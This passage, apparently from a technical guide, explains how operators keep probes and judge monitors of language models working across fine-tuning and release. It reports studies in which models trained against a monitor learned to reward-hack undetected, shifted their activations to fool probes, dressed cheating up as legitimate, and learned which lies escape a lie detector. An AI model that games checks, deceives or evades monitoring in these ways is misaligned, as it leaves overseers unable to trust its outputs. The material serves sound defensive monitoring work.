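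But the researchers trained the probe on a different model, Qwen2.5-32B, which they never fine-tuned, rather than on the 14B model before or after its fine-tuning. They ran the 14B model's finished replies through Qwen2.5-32B to get activations, so the fine-tuning couldn't move the features that the probe read. In this respect the probe worked like a judge, and it required similar compute.

Judges can also block jailbreaks. On a safety-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, before any harmless fine-tuning, blocking triggered by Qwen3Guard reduced the success rates of the two jailbreaks from 18.5% and 9.6% to 2.2% and 1.6%, while the probe reduced them to 2.2% and 3.5%. None of these attacks was designed to evade the monitor.

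### When training uses the monitor's score

A developer can try to stop a model from misbehaving by lowering its reward whenever a monitor flags an attempt. But the model can also avoid the penalty by misbehaving in ways the monitor misses.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. Most training runs that used an ordinary probe or judge to penalise cheating still produced a model that cheated. When trained against the probe, the model first exploited the probe's existing mistakes, then changed its own activations in ways that lowered the probe's scores. It could influence the judge only through its text, and it learned to make cheating look legitimate.

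After training, a person or another judge can still read misleading text, but a change in activations may not show in the reply. Such a change could also disrupt other tools that read activations.

Accuracy before training was a poor guide to which monitors would keep working. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made mistakes at random did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. This is because random mistakes have no pattern for a model to learn.

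A probe trained on examples of this kind of cheating suppressed it. But in new training runs, the probe came to score the model's activations 0.32 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than it would have scored the original model's. A model can therefore seem well behaved while its probe is becoming unreliable.

One way to prevent this is to take the activations from a frozen copy of the original model. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) did this when it used probes to reward Gemma 3 12B for correcting its own false claims. The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims, but only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the model itself becoming more accurate. The rest depended on probes that kept running after training and prompted the model to correct its answers.

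A frozen copy doesn't stop the model from changing its text. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, set up training so that an undetected lie was worth 2 points, an honest answer 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share $q$ of lies, a lie chosen at random earns on average

$$2(1-q) - q = 2 - 3q,$$

so lying at random pays only if $q$ is below one third. Yet with a detector that caught 57% of lies, one model ended up lying in 93% of its answers. It had learned which lies got through.

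Models trained against a lie detector mostly stayed honest when the detector caught more than about 90% of lies, or when training strongly penalised them for moving away from the original model. They also lied much less when they learned from a fixed set of answers rather than from their own attempts.

Anwar and Bakker (2026) note in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that training against a monitor can also weaken the connection between a model's written reasoning and what it does. They restored most or all of the lost connection in three models with an extra stage of training, but many developers instead avoid rewarding or penalising the reasoning directly.

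The usual precaution is to keep at least one monitor out of training. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), for example, used one judge for training and three other monitors for evaluation. The held-out monitor should work differently from the one used in training, since two probes on the same layer may fail together. Developers also shouldn't keep choosing the training run that scores best on the held-out monitor, because that makes the monitor part of the training.

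### What to measure at each release

Before a release, the operator can go through these steps:

1. Run the same stored exchanges through the old and new models and compare the probe's scores. Because the text is identical, any difference comes from the model.
2. Have the new model answer the test requests afresh, label its replies and run every monitor on them. In a small check by Duan, fine-tuning lowered the AUROC of probes on replies by 0.08, compared with 0.03 for probes on prompts.
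3. Measure the miss rate and false positive rate at the old threshold, then the miss rate at a threshold reset on new harmless traffic.
4. Report each kind of traffic separately. The mix of test sets that Kramár and colleagues used for Gemini is a good model.
5. If the system has several monitors, count again the cases that all of them miss, and check how much traffic a cascade now escalates.

For stored exchanges, the operator can compare the old and new results case by case. If $b$ harmful cases are newly missed and $c$ are newly caught, then

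$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

is usually between −2 and 2 when nothing but chance has changed. With 30 newly missed and 10 newly caught, $z$ is 3.2, so the monitor has almost certainly become worse.

After the release, the flag rate shows changes in false alarms much better than changes in misses. Suppose a monitor flags 500 of a million exchanges a day, and ten of the million are harmful. Chance alone moves the daily count by about 22. If the miss rate jumps from 10% to 50%, the monitor flags only four fewer exchanges a day, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. The operator therefore has to keep feeding known harmful cases through the live system and count how many the monitor catches.

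Score distributions give more detail:

| What the operator sees | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on stored text all shift by a similar amount | The update moved the probe's baseline | Reset the threshold |
| Scores of harmful and harmless stored text overlap more | The probe no longer fits the activations | Realign the probe, then retrain it if that fails |
| Stored text scores as before, but live scores shift | Users or the model's replies have changed | Label recent exchanges and add them to the tests |
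| Live scores pile up just below the threshold | Users or training may have adapted to the monitor | Review those exchanges and test with new attacks |

The last pattern appeared in Cundy and Gleave's experiment. Nearly all of the lying model's answers scored below the detector's threshold, but many scored well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught those answers but also caused more false alarms.

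A probe needs retraining when it still misses too much after realignment, and whenever the monitored model is built on a new base model. A judge needs new examples or instructions when it misreads the new model's style. If it fails because it can't follow the new model's work, more examples are unlikely to help, and the operator needs a stronger judge.

### When customers fine-tune their own copies

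Guan and colleagues' jailbreak results show that training on a harmless dataset can still leave a model unsafe. Before each customer's copy goes live, the host should therefore check whether the model still refuses harmful requests and whether the probe still works on it.

Testing the probe on prompts costs roughly $0.90, since running 2,000 stored exchanges of 1,000 tokens each through a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 18 minutes on the accelerator assumed in the earlier budget. The host can realign the probe using its own texts, without any of the customer's data. Testing on replies costs more, because the copy has to write them and someone has to label them.

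A host with thousands of copies may need to decide which to test most thoroughly. Quantized copies need only a spot check. Duan trained a model to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before any test of the updated model. When there was time to check 30% of the probes, choosing them this way found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler selection methods. A host can use such predictions to decide what to test first, but it still has to run the tests.

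If a probe fails and realignment doesn't fix it, the host can run the customer's exchanges through an unmodified copy of the model and apply the original probe to that copy, or use a judge. Both options require running a second model, and neither can detect a secret that exists only in the customer's weights.

Some customers may choose training data to disable the probe. A probe that passes tests on ordinary text could still fail on the requests such a customer cares about. For the most dangerous harms, the host should therefore also run a monitor whose weights and activations the customer's training can't change.
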